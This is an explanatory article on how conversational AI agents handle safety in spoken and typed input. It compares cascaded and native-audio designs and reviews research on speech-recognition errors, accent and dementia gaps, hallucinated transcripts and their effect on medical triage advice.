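# Safety behaviour of conversational AI agents in text and in speech

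## How text and speech reach a conversational agent

A conversational AI agent is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It usually runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and avoid harm. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People first used all three by typing and can now also speak to them. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice conversation and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

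Speech and text reach the language model by different routes, which vary between products, but users expect the same advice whether they speak or type a question. The difference in routes matters most for safety behaviour, meaning what an agent does to avoid harm: refusing, warning, asking a further question, referring the user to a person or an emergency service, and following the safety rules of its operator (the business or organisation that deploys it).

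### One request by two routes

Suppose a person taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, types, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, so a good reply warns against it and suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor. The app adds the question to the conversation so far and to any instructions the operator wrote in advance. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates its reply one token at a time. The person can reread the question before sending it, and it arrives exactly as typed, including any spelling mistakes.

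When the same person says it aloud to a cascaded system, a voice agent made of separate parts that run in sequence, speech recognition first turns the recording into a transcript. The transcript leaves out vocal cues, which are whatever a voice conveys beyond the words (apparent age, sex, accent, emotion). It usually also leaves out the recogniser's uncertainty. The software weighs several candidate words for a stretch of sound and typically passes on only the most likely one, so a doubtful "warfarin" appears in the transcript just as a clearly recognised "back" does.

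The text language model receives a transcript of the user's speech in place of typed words, with no recording to check it against. The model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software turns it into a synthetic voice, dropping anything that only works on a screen, such as a link. The standard measure of transcription accuracy is word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided by the number of words spoken), which counts a missing drug name the same as a missing "the".

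The first ChatGPT Voice worked this way. OpenAI now describes it as slow and stilted, and says information was lost between the models. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) list tone and pacing among the cues that such chains ignored. Dictation uses only the first step of the chain. According to Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*, the words appear in the message box, where the user can correct them before sending. Users seldom have a chance to make such corrections in live conversation.

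A native-audio model takes in sound without first converting it to a transcript. If the person asking about ibuprofen is slurring or short of breath, some trace of the slurring or breathlessness can reach the model that answers. In a plain cascade, that model receives only the transcript, so these signs are lost unless a developer adds a separate component to detect them and report them in words.

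### Inside a native-audio model

Developers rarely build these models from scratch. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) describes the usual method as attaching a two-part speech front end to a text model that has already been through safety training.

The audio encoder is a neural network that receives the recording in short slices and produces a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each describing the sound around one moment. These vectors are not yet in a form the text model can use. A text model represents every token as a vector of some fixed length d, while the encoder's vectors have a different length m. A connecting layer, which engineers call an adapter or a projector, converts one into the other. In its simplest form it multiplies each encoder vector h by a learned matrix W and adds a learned offset b:

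z = Wh + b

W has d rows and m columns, so z has length d and can be placed in the input sequence beside ordinary tokens. The text model then processes one sequence containing the operator's instructions as text and the user's question as sound. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the spoken word "warfarin" has the same representation as the typed word. Training brings the two representations close enough for useful answers, but researchers have to measure how close they are for safety purposes.

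The parts are interchangeable to some extent. Of the five models Foo and Lee examined, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 use the same text model but different connecting layers and different variants of the encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition system. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 both build on the text model Llama 3.1.

A system can also take in sound by rounding each stretch of speech to the nearest unit in a fixed inventory. Developers can add these units to the model's vocabulary as extra tokens. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, point out that this rounding reduces timing information and fine acoustic detail, whereas continuous vectors preserve more of the voice. So a native-audio model also discards information, but later and less drastically than a transcript does. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues reserve "audio-native"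 for systems that reason over speech with minimal reliance on text, and put models like Qwen2-Audio in a separate multimodal class. The more common sense of "native-audio model" covers both, because both take in sound without a transcript.

Some designs are hybrids. For every utterance, DeSTA2.5 gives an unmodified text model both the vectors from the audio front end and a transcript from speech recognition. The model therefore receives the words as text, the form used in its safety training, along with information about the sound. The design alone does not determine which input the model relies on when the transcript is wrong.

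GPT‑Live, the family of models behind ChatGPT Voice since July 2026, is a different kind of hybrid. One model listens and speaks at the same time (engineers call this full-duplex) and passes questions that need web search or longer reasoning to a second model, which at launch was GPT‑5.5. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a version for outside developers, who choose a text model to be the second model. The company's sample code inserts the context of the conversation into a written prompt. If the voice model answers the warfarin question itself, it has received the question as sound, but if it delegates the way the sample code does, the second model receives the question as text.

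### Where safety behaviour resides

The warning about ibuprofen may come from the model's training, in which developers reward good responses to risky requests until the model gives them without being told to. Or it may come from the operator's written instructions, which the app places before the conversation. For example, a pharmacy chain might tell the agent to refer every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. A model usually follows such instructions, but is not guaranteed to.

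Rules in code are more rigid. An ordinary program can display an emergency number every time the words "chest pain" occur, provided the words reach it. The last place is a guard model, a separate model that checks requests or replies for harmful content and can block or redirect them.

In a cascade, all of these can operate on the transcript, so a developer can carry them over from the text product unchanged, but any errors in the transcript will affect them. With a native-audio model, training and instructions act on the model that receives the sound, but a code rule that matches words or a guard model that reads text needs a transcript, which the answering model does not use.

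GPT‑Live, for example, handles audio without turns, but parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still require separate messages from user and assistant. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server constructs those messages from partial transcripts and timing signals during the conversation. The text of the newest message, and even the speaker it is assigned to, can change as more speech arrives. Finalising a message too early fragments the record, while waiting delays every feature that depends on the transcript. A wrongly transcribed word can therefore still cause a text-based safeguard to err, even when the voice model processed the word correctly.

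OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safety measures at several of these points. OpenAI gave the voice models their own safety training. When a voice model hands work to another model, that work reflects the other model's training, so the safety training that applies to a spoken question depends on whether the voice model hands it over. During the conversation, automated checks run on both the user's input and the model's output. If they find something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call. OpenAI also applies the same monitoring and enforcement that it uses for its text models.

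In a native-audio model, the text model inherited from the original developers appears to have a large influence on refusals. Foo and Lee found that the tendency to refuse depended far more on the text model's middle and later layers than on the features they tested where it connects to the audio front end, though they do not claim that the refusal is computed in those layers.

### Consistency, correctness and the paired test

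An agent is consistent across text and speech when it makes the same decision for the same content, even if the wording differs. For example, a spoken reply half as long as the written one is consistent with it if both warn the user against taking ibuprofen.

An agent can be consistent across text and speech and still be wrong, as when it approves the ibuprofen in both. If the developer then corrects only the typed answer, the agent becomes right more often but less consistent. Measures of harm are also incomplete. An unsafe rate is the share of responses that a study judges harmful, by its own definition, and an agent can bring it to zero by declining every request. Careful studies therefore also count over-refusal, which is when an agent declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

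"The same content" is harder to define in speech than in text. If a caller gasps between words, the transcript may match a typed question, but a nurse doing triage (deciding how urgently a person needs care) would treat the two cases differently, and perhaps the agent should too. Harmful requests are simpler, because the speaker's tone should not decide whether the agent complies. Under Aloufi and colleagues' definition of safety for audio models, a model must identify and mitigate harmful requests whatever they sound like.

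Researchers check consistency with a paired test, in which they give an agent the same content in two forms, such as typed and spoken, and compare the responses item by item. To evaluate safety, Aloufi and colleagues took 100 prompts in each of fourteen unsafe categories and had a speech synthesiser read all of them in one neutral female voice with an American accent. Because the voice stayed the same, differences between speakers can't explain differences between the responses. The comparison has to be item by item because totals can hide disagreement. If an agent refuses 80 of 100 typed requests and 80 of the same 100 when spoken, the refusal rates are identical, but the decisions may differ on as many as 40 requests. OpenAI's published tests of disallowed content for GPT‑Live compare it with the older Advanced Voice Mode, so they show whether voice has improved but not how closely it matches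 text.

### The case for each design

The argument for a cascade is that the same safety-trained text model can handle both typed and spoken requests. If the transcript is correct, the model receives the same input as it would from a typed request, so years of work on refusals, guard models and tests for text also apply to speech. An operator can also read the transcript to see what the model received. Aloufi and colleagues agree that mature text-based methods are an advantage, but add that transcription errors accumulate and that, when a cascade goes wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the acoustic processing or the language model caused the problem.

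The advantage also depends on the developer using the same model for speech and text. Until July 2026, Claude's voice mode ran only on Haiku, which Anthropic had chosen for speed, while people who typed could use larger models such as Opus. Even a perfectly transcribed question could therefore be answered by a different model than the same question typed.

A native-audio model processes speech without first converting it to a lossy transcript. It can use the sound itself where a speech recogniser would have to choose one spelling, and it receives vocal cues that might reveal distress, intoxication or a child on the line. However, the richer input also gives accent and emotion more ways to influence decisions they should not affect. Whether safety training done largely on written text carries over to audio, and whether the benefits of audio input outweigh its drawbacks, are empirical questions,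 and the answers may differ between a poison-control line and a restaurant booking service.

### Voice products in late 2026

ChatGPT has offered all of the main designs side by side. Standard Voice is the cascade. Advanced Voice uses a single model that takes in and produces audio but waits for the user to finish before it replies. GPT‑Live removed that wait. OpenAI will retire the two older modes on December 11, 2026, according to its *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), release notes partly in Filipino. Live video and screen sharing will stay on Advanced Voice until GPT‑Live supports them. By November, nearly all ChatGPT voice users had moved to GPT‑Live. An updated version, GPT‑Live‑1.1, and a smaller one named Quip began to reach users in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI has described in some detail how audio travels to and from GPT‑Live, but its launch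 announcement, engineering account and system card do not describe the encoder or connecting layer inside the model.

OpenAI also sells GPT‑Realtime‑2 to developers who build their own voice agents. *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced it as OpenAI's first voice model with GPT‑5-class reasoning. Microsoft, which resells the model, lists it in its catalogue entry *gpt-realtime-2* as a speech-to-speech model that processes live audio and generates audio in reply, which makes it a native-audio model.

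Anthropic has disclosed less about Claude. Since July 2026, paying users have been able to talk to Opus and Sonnet as well as Haiku. Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026) says that voice uses the fastest version of whichever model the user selects, but doesn't explain how that version differs. In Engadget's *Claude's voice mode just got smarter*, a spokesperson said the architecture is turn-based, meaning Claude listens, pauses and then responds. Neither statement establishes whether the model receives sound or a transcript. According to the help page *Use voice mode*, the spoken prompt appears in the chat box as the user talks on the web and desktop, and the chat history keeps a written transcript. Both features are consistent with a cascade but don't prove one, because GPT‑Live‑1 supplies transcripts too.

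Google's Gemini Live is harder to classify. Based on Google's 2023 description, Aloufi and colleagues classify the Gemini models as processing audio and text together in a shared model. That classification covers the model family at an early stage, and a product built on the family could still pass speech through a recogniser before it reaches the model.

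## What speech recognition gets wrong

Transcription errors can affect both a cascaded agent's answers and the text-based safeguards around a native-audio model. Developers usually report transcript quality as word error rate, which is easy to compute and compare but is a poor guide to whether the mistakes are dangerous.

### Word error rate

To calculate word error rate (WER), a person writes down exactly what the speaker said. Software then finds the smallest number of changes that would turn this reference text into the recogniser's output:

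WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the reference, and S, D and I are the numbers of words that the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted. A perfect transcript has a WER of zero. WER has no upper limit, because a recogniser can insert any number of words.

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding" and a transcript that reads "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 20%. But if that sentence is part of a 200-word call and the recogniser gets everything else right, the WER is 1/200, or 0.5%, which looks excellent. If another recogniser transcribes the bleeding correctly but drops ten "um"s and "er"s from the same call, its WER is 10/200, or 5%. That is ten times higher, although the transcript lost nothing of medical importance.

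Researchers also have to decide whether to count fillers. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says, "H- he wanted to, they were um, ball, they were having a ball". The reference transcript has 13 words if every fragment counts, and eight if it keeps only "he wanted to, they were having a ball". A recogniser that outputs the eight-word version has a WER of 38% against the longer reference and zero against the shorter one. Amazon's service kept fillers by default when Mei and colleagues tested it, while most of its competitors removed them. Error rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both cleaned the text in the same way.

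### Errors that change the meaning

For safety, it is more useful to sort errors by what they change:

| Kind of error | Spoken | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "no chest pain" | "chest pain" |
| Number or unit | "10 mg" | "100 mg" |
| Time span | "two days" | "two weeks" |
| Drug name | "hydroxyzine" (an antihistamine) | "hydralazine" (a blood pressure drug) |
| Invented or overheard speech | silence | "thank you for watching" |

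Most of these transcripts are fluent and plausible, so a person or language model reading them has no obvious reason to suspect a mistake. How much an error matters depends on the conversation. The examples of negation, number and time span come from instructions Ellis and colleagues gave an automated judge of transcripts. Those instructions class "two days" becoming "two weeks" as a minor error, although the duration of some symptoms determines how soon a person needs care.

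Medical terms account for a disproportionate share of the errors that change meaning. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Nolan and Burke (2026) used NotebookLM, a Google product built on a language model, to transcribe 12 recorded consultations between medical students and three actors playing the same patient case. On average, it replaced or omitted 3.3% of the words, or about 73 words in a 14-minute conversation. About 19 errors in each conversation changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms made up 15% of all word errors but 42% of the meaning-changing ones, and the mistranscribed terms included the drug names atorvastatin and lisinopril. Giving NotebookLM the expected terms in advance did not help.

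NotebookLM transcribed 7.2% of the patients' words incorrectly, compared with 1.9% of the students'. This is a concern because a patient-facing agent depends entirely on the patient's side of the conversation. However, only three actors played the patients, and the error rate ranged from 4.2% for one to 8.7% for another, so individual voices may explain much of the difference.

Better sound reduced word errors more than it reduced errors that changed the meaning. When pairs of speakers re-enacted six of the conversations near a good microphone, without talking over each other, the share of wrong or missing words fell by more than two thirds, from 3.2% to 1.0%. Meaning-changing errors fell by only about half, from 19 per conversation to 10. A developer who tracked only word error rate would have overestimated how much the transcripts improved.

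When a second voice is audible, speech recognition can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. In the original recordings, NotebookLM misattributed an average of 48 words per consultation. An agent in someone's kitchen might similarly mistake a relative or a television for the user. If it transcribed every word correctly but treated another person's symptoms as the user's, a word error rate calculated over all audible speech would still be zero.

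### How clinicians judged the errors

Ellis and colleagues tested whether word error rate tracks clinical risk. Most of them work at Ufonia, the company behind Dora, a language-model agent that calls patients after cataract surgery. Google's Chirp recogniser transcribed 21 real Dora calls, and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed 21 mock consultations with a general practitioner from a public dataset. From these conversations they selected 298 patient utterances, averaging 11 words, in which the transcript differed from the reference.

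Two ophthalmologists compared the two versions of each utterance, with the preceding lines of conversation for context. They judged whether a reader who had only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and graded the change as having no clinical impact, minimal impact or significant impact. They gave the same grade to 79% of the utterances. Because most utterances fell into the "no impact" grade, two people would often agree by chance, so Ellis and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

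κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.54, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. The clinicians' agreement was therefore slightly more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly over whether an error had no impact or minimal impact, and then met to settle on a final grade for each utterance.

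Ellis and colleagues compared these grades with 28 automatic measures, after setting aside 20 utterances whose transcripts differed only in fillers. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between word error rate (WER) and clinical impact was 0.21. WER averaged about 15 percentage points higher for utterances with a significant change than for harmless ones, so it is of some use but a poor guide to which transcripts are dangerous. Measures designed to compare meaning did somewhat better. The best was a small model that estimates whether two sentences imply each other, with an absolute correlation of 0.42.

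Two utterances show how error measures can rank transcripts wrongly. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up, which can be signs of a life-threatening allergic reaction. The patient answered "not throat" and described a feeling in the lips. "Not throat" was transcribed as "not so", which no longer rules out the throat. The clinicians graded the change as significant, yet the word error rate (WER) was only 12%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which was transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". That transcript had a WER of 33% and no clinical impact, but it scored worse than the first on all 28 measures.

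The automated judge did much better. It consists of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a set of instructions that an optimisation program revised repeatedly, using 248 of the graded utterances. The program penalised the judge most heavily for passing a significant error as harmless. On the remaining 50 utterances, the judge matched the clinicians' final grades 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. The clinicians' initial grades matched the final ones 94% and 80% of the time, though this comparison slightly favours the clinicians because they set the final grades themselves. The judge needs the correct text to compare with the transcript, so it can help a developer evaluate a recogniser but cannot catch an error during a live call, when no correct text exists.

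The study is small, with a test of only 50 utterances, so each one is worth two percentage points. Both clinicians were eye specialists, although more than half of the utterances came from general practice. Ellis and colleagues also deliberately made the sample rich in errors by excluding perfect transcripts and adding extra ones with a WER of 40% or more, which brought the average to 51%. The proportion of dangerous errors in the sample therefore does not show how often they occur in ordinary calls. Excluding perfect transcripts probably also weakened the correlations, because a perfect transcript would correctly score as harmless on any measure. Nolan and Burke's whole conversations are a useful complement because they contained errors that changed the meaning at a WER that most buyers would consider good.

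### Who is misheard more often

An average error rate also hides large differences between speakers. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings, most of which include people who learned English as a second language. For each set, they calculated the gap in WER between a standard accent (mainstream American or southern British) and the accent with the most errors. Averaged over the recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. These averages include older systems and always use the worst-recognised accent, so they do not describe a typical speaker with an accent. But some of the latest recognisers still had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech.

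Newer recognisers do not reliably close the gap. It narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the most recent releases. Metzger and colleagues attribute the problem partly to what developers measure. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports took any account of accent diversity, so a new model can perform much worse than an older one for some speakers without affecting its published results. In one set of recordings, for example, the WER for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of Whisper.

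The best-known figures on race date from 2020. That year, according to *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found higher error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers in the United States. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports that the average error rate for Black speakers was almost double that for white speakers, and cites later evidence that the cause is pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. The systems tested are now at least six years old, so the ratio may not hold for current ones.

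Illness can also affect recognition. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. With two of the smaller Whisper models, the WER was 0.32 for people with dementia and about 0.12 for people with normal cognition. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* (Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures for the same experiment, 0.21 and 0.08, but in both papers the rate was more than twice as high for people with dementia. It was not significantly higher for people with mild cognitive impairment.

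The larger of the two models narrowed the dementia gap, so current recognisers may do better. But the participants were reading aloud, and Cohn and colleagues expect a wider gap in spontaneous speech. Quieter speech was associated with more errors. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of dementia speech, reports that Whisper sometimes produced no text when a speaker's voice was low, and that it tended to merge an "um" with the following word and get that word wrong.

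Commercial services have similar trouble with the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Mei and colleagues tested six services in October 2023 and found error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for a control group. The best service had a word error rate (WER) of 12% for people with aphasia and 6% for the control group. Aphasia often impairs writing and typing too, so many of these speakers cannot simply switch to the text version of an agent.

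### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers can also produce sentences when nobody is talking. Word error rate is then undefined because N is zero, so researchers count how often a recording without speech yields any text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran several versions of Whisper without filtering their output. The large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds.

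Whisper has a built-in filter that discards output when the model estimates that a clip probably contains no speech. Even with the filter on, Whisper large-v3 invented text for 21% to 76% of clips without speech, depending on the dataset (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*).

The part of Whisper that generates the transcript causes these errors. It works much like a language model, predicting each piece of text from the audio and the text so far. When the audio provides little evidence, it relies mainly on which words usually follow one another. This helps Whisper recognise a mumbled word, but it also leads Whisper to write a fluent sentence when there are no words to recognise.

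Tests on carefully prepared speech mostly miss this problem. Zolkepli searched existing audio collections for clips on which Whisper repeated itself at length or produced words where a separate speech detector found none. In AudioSet, a collection of uncut YouTube clips, 54.7% met one of these criteria, compared with 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but includes only segments cut to speech. A microphone left open while a caller looks for a pill bottle records audio more like AudioSet's.

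Entirely invented sentences are much rarer when someone is speaking. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips of interview speech through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

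Training a recogniser to invent fewer words can also make it miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper, whose developers had included recordings without speech in its training, produced words for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of the real short phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. A missing phrase can be as dangerous as an invented one if it contained the symptom. Reducing invented words does not have to mean missing more real ones, however. Zolkepli trained Whisper on both recordings without speech and recordings of a voice actually saying the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting version produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases, although it still produced words for nearly half of the real recordings that contained no voice.

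### Spoken and typed wording

Even a perfect transcript differs from what the same person would have typed. Someone asking the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin aloud could say, "So my back's gone again and I've got, um, ibuprofen in the house, but I'm on warfarin, so is that, can I take that?" This contains the same facts as the typed version, but the model has to find the question and connect "that" to the right drug.

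One reason for the difference is that a speaker has to think and compose at the same time. Chen, Lyell and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Speech Recognition on Problem Solving and Recall*, asked 50 university staff and students to answer a simulated health agent's questions about diet and exercise, sometimes by typing and sometimes by speaking. Participants rated speaking as more mentally demanding, with a median of 5.2 against 3.2 for typing on the harder tasks. Some struggled to work out an answer while forming a sentence. They also complained that they could not take back what they had said, and that "um" and "er" appeared in their answers.

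The participants did not make significantly more mistakes when speaking, perhaps because many of them checked their answers carefully against the written scenario. Chen and colleagues measured effort and accuracy but not wording, so their evidence on how the answers differed comes from the participants' comments. More than half of the participants never used speech recognition in daily life, and people who talk to an agent every day may find speaking easier.

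Experience with a particular device also affects how people word their requests. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and Huang, 2024) reports a study that placed Amazon Echo speakers in the homes of 15 older adults for four weeks. Earlier research reviewed in the paper describes older people's speech to such devices as wordy and hesitant. That research also found that older users prefer to talk conversationally at first, but reluctantly switch to scripted, self-contained queries when an assistant keeps losing the context, including when they ask about health. Language models handle loose phrasing better than the older assistants did, so users may now have less reason to adapt. If they stop adapting, spoken requests could become less like typed ones.

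Reading typed prompts aloud in a paired test, as Aloufi and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the sound, but it does not measure how an agent responds to a question worded as a person would say it.

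## How a misheard word changes the advice

Many transcription errors never affect the user. The wrong word may not matter, or the language model may infer the right one from the rest of the sentence. The errors that change the advice tend to produce a sentence that still makes sense but describes a different situation.

### From "two hours" to "two days"

In this hypothetical example, a clinic's phone line uses a cascaded agent. A caller says, "The pain has been really intense for the last two hours," and the recogniser transcribes "two hours" as "two days". The spoken and transcribed sentences come from *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical transcription, but the clinic, its rule and the reply are invented.

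The clinic's call-routing program transfers a call to a nurse when the caller reports severe pain that began less than 12 hours ago. It finds "intense" and "two days" in the transcript, calculates 48 hours and leaves the call with the agent. The language model receives the same transcript and writes a reply for someone whose pain began two days ago, suggesting a painkiller and an appointment later in the week, which text-to-speech reads out fluently.

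Every part after the speech recogniser worked as designed. A manager who reads the transcript will see a properly handled call, and only the recording would reveal the mistake. The caller never sees the transcript, so they could catch the mistake only if the reply mentioned "two days".

A rule applied to a separate transcript would fail in the same way with a native-audio model, even if the model itself processed "two hours" correctly.

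### Why the model may not ask

In a plain cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, so it can detect an error only when a word does not fit. "Two days" fits the rest of the request. If the caller had also said that the pain started after lunch, the model could have detected the contradiction and generated a clarifying question, but a short request seldom contains the same fact twice.

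Language models are quite good at correcting misheard words that don't fit the context. *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) describes an assistant that shows scans and patient records to surgeons on spoken command. Its speech recogniser wrote "city" for "CT" and "long" for "lung". A language model then corrected all but a few of these commands, because a surgeon is much more likely to ask for a CT than a city. This kind of correction depends on the wrong word being less plausible than the right one, so it offers little protection when the misheard word also makes sense.

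A more capable language model may not help much either. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) found that recognition errors caused a similar relative drop in performance in language models of different ability. In Korean, a single wrong character could change the question. Jung and Choi conclude that the drop mostly reflects information lost during recognition, which no later component can recover from the transcript alone. In *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) warn that better reasoning could simply make an agent "more fluent at rationalizing incorrect inputs". They work at Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents talk to patients.

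Models also often answer questions when they lack the information they need. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, using spoken passages and written questions. They asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human readings of 26 passages. The recordings did not contain the answer to 126 of these questions, and the prompt allowed the systems to say so. A cascade built from Whisper and a small Qwen text model still answered 11.1% of the unanswerable questions when the voice was synthetic and 65.9% when it was human.

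The text model, prompt and questions were the same in both conditions, so Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the difference to transcription. In a larger set of human readings, for example, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario". Qwen2-Audio, a native-audio model, did no better. It answered 78.6% of the unanswerable questions with the synthetic voice and 72.2% with the human one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Asking it again would usually not have exposed the problem, because it gave the same verdict in all ten attempts for 92% of the unanswerable questions in the larger set.

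Both systems were small, and current commercial models may decline more often. But the gap between synthetic and human voices suggests that a paired test using a speech synthesiser, like the one by Aloufi and colleagues, could make a cascade look safer than it would be with real callers.

### Missed and false alarms

The error in the clinic example prevented a safety rule from applying, but an error can also trigger a rule that should not apply. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a patient says, "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript omits "don't", so the patient appears to report a possible sign of Lyme disease. In a third, someone can climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, but the transcript has "three or four steps", which suggests a much more serious illness.

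A program that only looks for the words "chest pain" will raise a false alarm at "no chest pain", even when the transcript is perfect. A program that also recognises negation avoids this false alarm, but it depends on the speech recogniser transcribing "no" correctly.

Some agents also search a medical database before they answer, and a misheard word can make the search return the wrong information. *MedSpeak* (2026), which presents a method for correcting medical transcripts, gives the example of "chorioretinitis", an inflammation in the eye, being transcribed as "chorioamnionitis", an infection during pregnancy. The agent would retrieve accurate information about the wrong disease, and its sources would make the answer look well supported.

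According to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, under-triage (treating a case as less urgent than it is) can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, whereas over-triage mainly increases the use of health services. Over-triage still does some harm, such as the unnecessary emergency visits and anxiety mentioned in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*.

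### The same consultation with and without noise

Jiang and colleagues measured how errors carry through to the output of a medical system. They started with 272 simulated consultations between doctors and patients in English, about 52 hours of audio covering five specialties. They then mixed background sound into each recording, so that the same dialogue existed in a clean version and several noisy ones. Some of the sound was ambient noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and some was other people talking. They set its loudness by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power P of the speech with that of the noise, in decibels (dB):

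SNR = 10 × log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

At 15 dB, the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise, but at 5 dB only about three times.

Whisper large-v3 transcribed every version. Qwen3-235B, a large language model, then turned each transcript into a clinical note with a triage label on a three-point scale and a set of safety flags, such as allergies and warning signs. The researchers kept the language model and its instructions the same for every version and turned off random variation as far as possible, so that differences between two notes on the same dialogue would come from the transcripts.

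To create a reference for judging the notes, GPT-5.2 broke the human-made transcript of each consultation into individual facts, and physicians corrected the result. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with this reference and scored it from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant at least one major error that could plausibly increase risk, such as a wrong duration or a missing warning sign, and a score of 1 meant a critical failure. The unsafe rate is the share of notes that scored 1 or 2.

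Ambient noise at 15 dB raised the word error rate from 16.54% to 17.25%, or about seven extra errors per thousand words. The unsafe rate doubled from 13.60% (37 notes) to 27.21% (74 notes). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a paired significance test gives p < 0.001 even in the least favourable case, where none of the original 37 consultations are among the later 74. The average score fell only from 4.62 to 4.45, so a developer looking at averages could have missed the problem.

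| Added sound | Unsafe notes | Notes with a new false critical flag | Same triage label as clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | – | – |
| Ambient noise, 15 dB | 27.2% | 44.1% | 93.0% |
| Ambient noise, 10 dB | 25.7% | 46.3% | 92.7% |
| Ambient noise, 5 dB | 40.4% | 66.2% | 91.5% |
| Background speech, 15 dB | 66.9% | 75.4% | 91.9% |
| Background speech, 10 dB | 78.7% | 83.5% | 91.5% |
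| Background speech, 5 dB | 91.5% | 92.3% | 82.0% |

With mild ambient noise, 93% of consultations kept the triage label they had received without noise, so noise caused new under-triage in at most 7% of them. Yet 44% of the notes gained at least one safety-critical flag that was neither in the reference nor in the note produced without noise. An operator who monitored only triage labels would have missed these false warnings.

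Jiang and colleagues suggest that ambient noise makes notes unsafe by corrupting a few important words, especially negations. This fits the results at 5 dB, where 39.7% of consultations had at least one negation error, compared with 19.1% in the clean recordings. At 15 dB, however, the share was only 20.2%. That is three more consultations with a negation error than in the clean recordings, against 37 more unsafe notes, so negation errors probably explain little of the doubling in unsafe notes. Other kinds of error may explain the rest. Qwen3 may also write a noticeably different note after almost any change to the transcript, even a harmless one. Jiang and colleagues could have tested this by rewording the clean transcripts without changing their meaning, but the experiment had no such control.

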